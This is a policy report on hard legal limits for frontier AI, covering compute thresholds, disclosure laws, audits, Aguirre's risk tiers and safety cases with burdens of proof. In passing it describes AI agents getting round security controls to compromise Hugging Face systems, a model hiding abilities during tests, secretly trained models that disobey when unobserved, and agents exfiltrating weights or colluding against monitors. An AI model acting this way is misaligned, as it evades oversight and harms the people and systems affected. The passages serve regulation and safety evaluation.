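# Hard legal limits on frontier AI: proof of safety, numerical risk bounds and compute caps

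## What the law already asks: registration, reporting and audit

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California enacted its statute in September 2025, the European Commission gained power to enforce the European Union's rules in August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to tell governments and the public how they manage the dangers of their models and what has gone wrong. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators also want hard limits, which are legal conditions that forbid an activity until the developer meets them, regardless of the developer's own judgment. How much such limits would add depends on what the existing rules already do.

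### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That description is too vague for a statute, because a developer needs to know before training starts whether the law will apply. Most laws therefore identify frontier models by the computing power, or compute, used to train them.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on real numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would reach the threshold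 in about 29 days.

Compute is useful to regulators because it roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls smoothly as training compute grows along with the training data and the number of adjustable values in the model. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve with compute, but less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Compute is also practical to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards. And because frontier training is so expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

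However, a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. According to estimates in the same article, these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about two and a half years later, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large mass of data, whereas the EU AI Act also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and letting regulators update it. Current law uses thresholds in this way. A developer may lawfully cross one, but then takes on a set of duties.

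### What developers must disclose

The EU comes closest to a registration system. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The AI Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says the Act's safety duties apply to every such developer whose model is deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, part of the Commission, grants a waiver.

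California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses on plans. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group to draft a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI law, dates SB 53's enactment to 29 September 2025.

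The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights (the learned values that make up the model) from theft and uses third parties. A risk is catastrophic under the statute if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Kodama and Chen stress that the framework is binding once published. A developer that breaks its commitments faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

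Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Internal use matters because a company may run its strongest model on its own research for months before releasing it. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

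Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend this design as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. Legislators who act early may lock in poor rules, but waiting for more evidence may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check their claims. On this view, the law is partly a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Ziosi and colleagues add that California will have to do more on reporting, evaluation and AI-driven AI research.

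New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and quicker incident reports. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53.

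All these regimes require developers to report accidents. The table lists their deadlines and those in AB 1, a bill now before the California legislature. The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
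| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| AB 1 (California, proposed) | Critical safety incident, with a wider definition | 24 hours |
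| | Imminent risk to life | 1 hour |

The definition of an incident has turned out to matter more than the reporting deadline. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI got around security controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her official summary of AB 1, states that it is unclear whether this attack, or any other incident of the past year, met SB 53's threshold for a report. The doubt arises because three of the statute's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, and a break-in that hurt nobody may involve no such deception. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from companies that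 chose to disclose them.

Whistleblower protection is a partial remedy because it lets employees report risks through a channel the company does not control. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies that have signed the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risk.

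### How the EU Code treats acceptable risk

Unlike the American statutes, the Code of Practice requires a developer to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable and to give reasons. Its safety chapter applies to companies that have signed it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

The chapter's fourth commitment sets out the procedure. It covers four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and any others the developer identifies. For each named risk, the developer must define a series of measurable risk tiers. Each tier must be based on what the model can do, and the developer may add the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.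 For biological weapons, a developer might set one tier at giving a novice useful help with a known pathogen and a higher one at helping an expert design a new pathogen.

Next, the developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It might accept a model in the lower tier only with certain safeguards in place. The decision must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests and failed safeguards. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. When it proceeds to release, it must give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

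The Code comes closer than any other rule in force to a risk bound, a numerical ceiling on the probability of a defined harm, but it sets no number. A developer has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but may express the answer in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, so one company could accept the risk from a model that another would reject, and both could be following the Code.

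The Commission can contest a company's reasoning. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with billions in revenue, that fine could be far larger than California's $1 million per violation.

### Audit, from hired evaluators to embedded ones

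The EU Code requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Where security permits, they may also get access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with few guardrails.

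American law requires less auditing. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no Californian statute requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors. An audit under the scheme is relevant to a company's liability in a later lawsuit but does not decide it. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets standards for their independence, but it does not require developers to be audited. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models. The provision is part of an economic development bill and will lapse unless both chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

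On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to have internal controls, audits and board oversight. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI; later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the promises legal force.

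In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist.

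California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would make the audit compulsory and much more intrusive. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 as a revision of SB 53. Its main provision is the embedded evaluator, an independent examiner whom the state assigns to work inside a large frontier developer. While an outside auditor typically sees one model for a few weeks before release, an embedded evaluator could follow the work as it happens, including internal use of models the company may never sell.

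The bill would also widen the law's reach. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses AB 1, reports that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, to the list of catastrophic risks. A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a well-funded laboratory could qualify before it has anything to sell. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these could suspend a model's training, use or release.

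AB 1 is a long way from being law. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session really starts on 4 January 2027, and Californian statutes usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat them as urgent. Congress could also preempt the bill. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

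### Who sets the standard, and who can refuse

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, and under the rules now in force the company writes most of that standard. SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, which the developer may revise if it publishes the new version and justifies the change. The Code holds signatories to tiers they define themselves, subject to challenge by the Commission, and the Accord leaves the minimum standards to the companies. Evaluators also work on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them, and the recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would have California set baseline standards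 itself, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

The other gap is that none of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act requires a developer to get official approval before it begins a training run or releases a model. The Commission can pull a model from the European market once it has found a problem, and AB 1's emergency orders would give California a similar power that also covers training. In both cases, the developer may go ahead on its own assessment until the government notices the danger and acts.

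## What makes a limit hard

A hard limit forbids an activity unless a legal condition holds, whatever the developer thinks of the risk. The condition must also be one that some models or companies would fail even after completing every form, just as a learner driver can fill in the application correctly and still fail the road test. This excludes reporting duties, which a developer can meet however dangerous its model is. One such duty is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

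### Triggers, duties of care and promises

A trigger threshold decides who has duties, and crossing it is lawful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects those above it to more scrutiny. The EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP fits this definition, since a company that trains a model above it takes on duties but may train as many such models as it likes. The line alone does not settle who is covered, because the regulator may also consider a model's capabilities or number of users, and a scientific panel can flag models below the line.

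The same compute threshold can be a hard limit in one proposal but not in another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires licensing or monitoring. One proposal in the survey sets its strict threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while two others use 10²⁵ as a regulated threshold. Licensing also differs from monitoring because it lets an authority refuse permission for an activity rather than only observe it.

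The clause about 50 deaths or $1 billion in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act sets how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic, but gives no figure for how likely it must be. The federal bill uses only the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which surely includes a one-in-ten chance but might not include one in a million. The clause also forbids nothing, because it is a definition on which other duties depend. To turn it into a hard limit, a legislature would have to add a probability and a prohibition, for example by banning the release of any model whose yearly chance of causing such an incident exceeds a stated figure.

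The FRONTIER Act does contain a standard for acceptable risk, but the standard is a comparison. A developer has done enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. One natural way to write this is

Σ pᵢbᵢ > Σ qⱼhⱼ

where each benefit bᵢ has probability pᵢ and each catastrophic harm hⱼ has probability qⱼ. Suppose two models each carry a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the first has expected benefits of $50 million, it fails. If the second has expected benefits of $5 billion, it passes, although the danger to the public is identical. A fixed ceiling on the chance of disaster would treat the two alike.

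*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), describes the main parts of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages for critical harms that resulted from a lack of care. A court would have decided for itself what was reasonable, but it would have ruled on damages after the harm and judged the precautions more than the remaining danger. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a developer that took every customary precaution might still have a good defence against a charge of carelessness.

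The final text of SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, contained a similar prohibition. These were hard limits with a vague boundary, because each developer would have had to decide for itself what "unreasonable" meant, at least until a court ruled.

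Companies can also promise to stop. The frontier developers have all adopted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and their safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises the companies for setting these thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and adds that one company's weak thresholds put pressure on its rivals to match them. SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company may rewrite the framework, so it still decides where its thresholds are set.

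### The power to halt a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

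This halting power is not a hard limit, because the developer may carry on until an official decides to act. Once the Secretary serves an order, the order works like a hard limit. It forbids the activity regardless of the developer's view, and it must state the conditions for lifting it. If officials are slow, understaffed or unaware of a danger, a halting power leaves the model running, while a hard limit that requires approval keeps it switched off. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, calls the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

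The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage or a model's interference with an instruction to shut it down. Even then, the Secretary "may" give the order but would not have to.

### Conditional and absolute limits

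Hard limits come in two kinds. A conditional limit forbids an activity unless the developer shows that it is safe enough. An absolute limit forbids it until the law changes, regardless of the evidence about a particular model. A ban on training above a stated amount of compute is absolute, because a developer that exceeds the threshold breaks the law even if it can prove that its model is harmless.

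A conditional limit allows safe models only if somebody can judge the evidence that they are safe. An absolute limit doesn't require that judgment, because the government only has to measure the restricted quantity, but it also blocks some models that would have done no harm.

A September 2026 federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Sanders). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled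 Congress. The pause is unusual because only the government could end it, by getting the agency running, whatever a developer might prove.

The bill also shows that an absolute limit can be unclear about what it covers. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most writers reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability. Read literally, the bill's definition may cover models already on sale.

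### Aguirre's five tiers

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, places registration, audit, conditional limits and a ban on a single scale. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the race to build smarter-than-human AI. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. To prevent superintelligence, he wants compute caps to be "hard limits, and as unambiguous as possible", so that governments can verify them. He accepts that hard lines are more difficult to draw for systems below that level, and proposes graded requirements for them instead.

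The *Appendixes* to the essay define the three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but a self-driving car does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

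| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case bounding the risk of major harm "below authorized levels", plus independent audits, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
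| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below authorized levels, plus requirements that include security against hackers, human control, a kill switch nobody can remove, values in line with those of humans, and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | A model that also goes above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

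A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. RT-2 is the first level on the scale that is certainly a hard limit. At that level, a developer may train a model freely after registering it but may not deploy it without approval. RT-3 requires approval for training as well, and the limit at RT-4 is absolute.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, matches experts at a narrow task and does not act on its own, so it falls in RT-1. So does GPT-4, which Aguirre counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert. A current chatbot that answers at expert level in many subjects would be strong in two properties, generality and expertise, and belong at least in RT-2. It may well belong in RT-3, because the definition of autonomy covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and developers turn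 such models into agents by connecting them to software tools.

A current agent built on a frontier model belongs in RT-3. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems could certainly carry out many-step tasks with real-world consequences. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term Aguirre uses for RT-3 systems. Aguirre's March 2025 essay listed no existing example of full AGI. He designed the upper tiers for future systems, but a government that adopted them now would be applying them to the industry's main products, and the table has no rule for models already in use.

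### What the tiers leave open

The largest omission is the authorized level of risk. Aguirre gives no number for it and does not say who would set one. He also does not define "major harm", or say whether the level applies to one model or a whole company, or over what period. Without those details, a regulator could approve nearly everything or nearly nothing under the same text. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certifying AI systems, notes that no major framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how anyone could verify compliance.

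Smaller gaps in the table also matter. RT-2 requires a safety case "bounding" the risk and RT-3 requires one "guaranteeing" the bound, but the table does not specify how much stronger the evidence for RT-3 must be. It also does not identify the authority that approves an RT-3 model for deployment. The word "also" in RT-4 could mean that the ban applies only to systems already in RT-3, although Aguirre elsewhere proposes the compute caps for all AI models.

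Timing is a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators can measure different quantities at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only afterward. RT-3 requires approval before training based on abilities nobody has yet observed, so the developer or the regulator would have to predict them. The compute figures in RT-4 avoid this problem.

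Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that rules triggered by dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties, or not to disclose them, even though the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about AI risk. This objection is stronger against Aguirre's tiers than against a disclosure law, because a company that finds strong autonomy in its model could lose permission to release it. Independent testing would help, but Aguirre's scheme requires audits only once a model is in RT-2.

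The three properties are also an imperfect guide to danger. Aguirre concedes in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

### Model, company or country

Aguirre's tiers apply to models, as SB 1047's rules would have. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead. They take no position on how strict the rules should be.

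Part of their case is that training compute is a weak trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it reasons about a question, so some of its ability comes from compute used after training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in existing compute-threshold regimes, none of which attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a trained model. Aguirre's second cap, on operating speed, is an attempt to close this gap.

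Training compute is also hard to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. And if a regulated model produces a more efficient design, its successors could be more capable while staying under the threshold. Different states could treat these cases differently, and companies could arrange their compute accounting to stay just below the threshold.

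Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks themselves because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

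Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect companies to change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often. If a company tried to divide its spending among subsidiaries, courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem.

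Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of triggers based on the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount and answers most of this objection, but a developer that can build a dangerous model cheaply, the concern DeepSeek raises, would still escape a $1 billion trigger. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers a company once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company's duties then grow with its revenue and AI spending.

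Whom a hard limit covers is a separate choice from what it forbids. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in rules that do not have to define a "new model", because a company can report on all its systems at regular intervals. That advantage largely disappears once the law requires approval for each release, since the regulator has to know which changes need fresh approval. The FRONTIER Act addresses a version of this problem by extending its emergency orders to modified copies of a suspended model and to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. The alternative is to license the company's whole operation, as governments do with nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this approach as the strict end of the range of options but do not endorse it.

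A limit can also apply to a country. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes an American export-control scheme that proposed easy access to advanced chips for trusted allies, denial for "nations of concern" and compute-based quotas for everyone else. Such a quota restricts how much computing power a country can acquire, but it does not stop a developer there from using most of that computing power for one very powerful model.

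Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on training compute alone. Different types of model need very different amounts of it, and the total does not show how many people will use the model or for what. They would use compute, if at all, only as a first filter. They were writing about compute as a trigger for regulatory requirements, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork for a harmless model or a missed report from a dangerous one. Under a ban, the same mistakes would prevent a harmless model from being built or leave a dangerous one legal. Aguirre defends a compute limit as a backstop that officials can measure and verify, though he calls it "somewhat blunt" because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. No one can yet measure or verify an authorized level of risk that has no number.

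## Who must prove what: safety cases and the burden of proof

Tests often leave it unclear whether a frontier model's risk is above or below a legal limit, even a numerical one. To settle what happens to such a model, the law also needs a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence falls short, and a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence has to be.

### One model under two rules

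Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. They give the model to half the volunteers in a laboratory trial. Those volunteers do slightly better than the others, but the group is too small to rule out luck. The model's written reasoning also includes several remarks that the exercise looks like a test, so the model may be hiding some of its abilities. The evaluators put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 percent.

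Whether a developer may release a model with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous depends on the burden and standard of proof. If the government must show that the model is more likely than not dangerous, the developer may release it, since 20 percent is well below that threshold. A rule requiring the developer to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is safe would block the release, because the developer can reach only 80 percent.

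This difference depends on how much must be proved as well as on who must prove it. If the second rule required the developer to show only that the model was more likely than not safe, an 80 percent probability of safety would be enough. A bill that places the burden on developers can therefore change very little if they have to prove little, and a bill that leaves the burden on the government can still be strict if the government has to prove little.

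John Kaplan, an American law professor, showed in 1968 how to derive a standard of proof from the costs of the two possible mistakes. His reasoning fits AI models too. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and B the benefit lost by holding back a harmless one. Release is the better choice if

pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is one half, which is the usual standard in civil trials. If H is 99 times as large as B, the cut-off falls to 1 percent, and the model in the example should stay in the laboratory. Much of the disagreement over who should prove what comes from different estimates of H.

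Lawyers also distinguish the burden of persuasion, which determines the outcome in the example, from a duty to produce evidence. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice impose only the duty to produce evidence, because a developer does not have to convince anyone else before releasing a model.

### Affirmative safety and the evidence for it

Affirmative safety is the rule that a developer must show that risk is acceptable before it acts, so missing evidence counts against the developer. Miotti (2025) argues for this rule in *Taking control*, first written with Akash Wasil for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He presents it as an alternative to responsible scaling policies, which Anthropic and the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) had recently proposed. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger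 safeguards once it finds them. Miotti objects that development continues until an auditor has clear evidence of danger, and by then the dangerous model already exists. A company may also break its own policy if it believes a competitor is creating an unacceptable risk. And the tests would have to cover every dangerous ability in every scenario, but nobody has a complete list of either.

The first of these criticisms no longer applies to every such policy. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. The lack of evidence counted against Anthropic, but only because Anthropic had chosen that rule.

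Miotti would make the rule compulsory and apply it before training as well as before release. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes possible evidence. Under its scheme, regulators name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, such as 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. The developer must then show that its activities keep every risk below its limit.

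Some of the evidence would come from tests of the model's behaviour, and it becomes more convincing as the tests become more numerous, more varied and closer to real use. In one useful experiment, called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between a novice's and an expert's, the novice helps train the system by giving feedback. The expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or has learned to give wrong answers that the novice would believe. If it has learned to give such answers, the training method does not prevent deception, and a developer should not rely on that method for models whose answers no human can check.

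Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about the model's internal workings. A regulator could give a developer 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, some of them secretly trained to disobey when the overseer seems inattentive. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models using only its tools for reading internal activity, and repeat this in different settings. In a simpler exercise, the developer would predict what its model will do in situations the model has not met before. Evidence could also come from the training process, ideally as mathematical proofs about the resulting system.

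The organisational evidence would cover information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to emergencies. These matter because technical results hold only under certain conditions. Tests of a model with its safeguards in place reveal little about that model once someone has stolen a copy and removed the safeguards, and a monitoring system does not protect anyone if staff ignore its alerts.

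### How a safety case fits together

A safety case connects such evidence to a conclusion. The method comes from older industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to have a safety case accepted by the regulator before they could operate.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI in six steps. A company that wants to sell an AI agent for software work would first define the whole system being judged, including the agent, the software around it and the people who supervise it, and the setting in which customers will use it. Second, it names the outcomes it must prevent, such as the agent copying its own weights to an outside server. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers cannot retrain the agent. Fourth, it divides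 the system into parts, perhaps the individual agents and the monitor that watches them. Fifth, it works out how each part could cause a bad outcome alone. Sixth, it considers the parts together, since a thousand agents might cooperate to do something one agent could not, or a single flaw might disable every copy of the monitor.

The argument at each step can be that the system cannot cause the harm, that controls would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that AI advisers with a good record judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but the argument weakens as models improve, so a developer relying on it will eventually need one of the others.

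The weakness of any safety case is that its writer usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. To guard against this, Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also commission a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous, and decide between the two much as a court would. They also want regulators to keep checking the assumptions after approval and to withdraw approval quickly if one fails.

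### How the bills divide the burden

The first version of California's SB 1047, from February 2024, came close to affirmative safety. Before training a covered model, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a margin of error and later modifications. The developer certified this itself, under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's duties. A developer that could not exclude the danger took on those duties, including the "full shutdown" capability, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the bill's controversial requirements. Inconclusive evidence therefore led to regulation but did not automatically stop the project. Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then dropped it.

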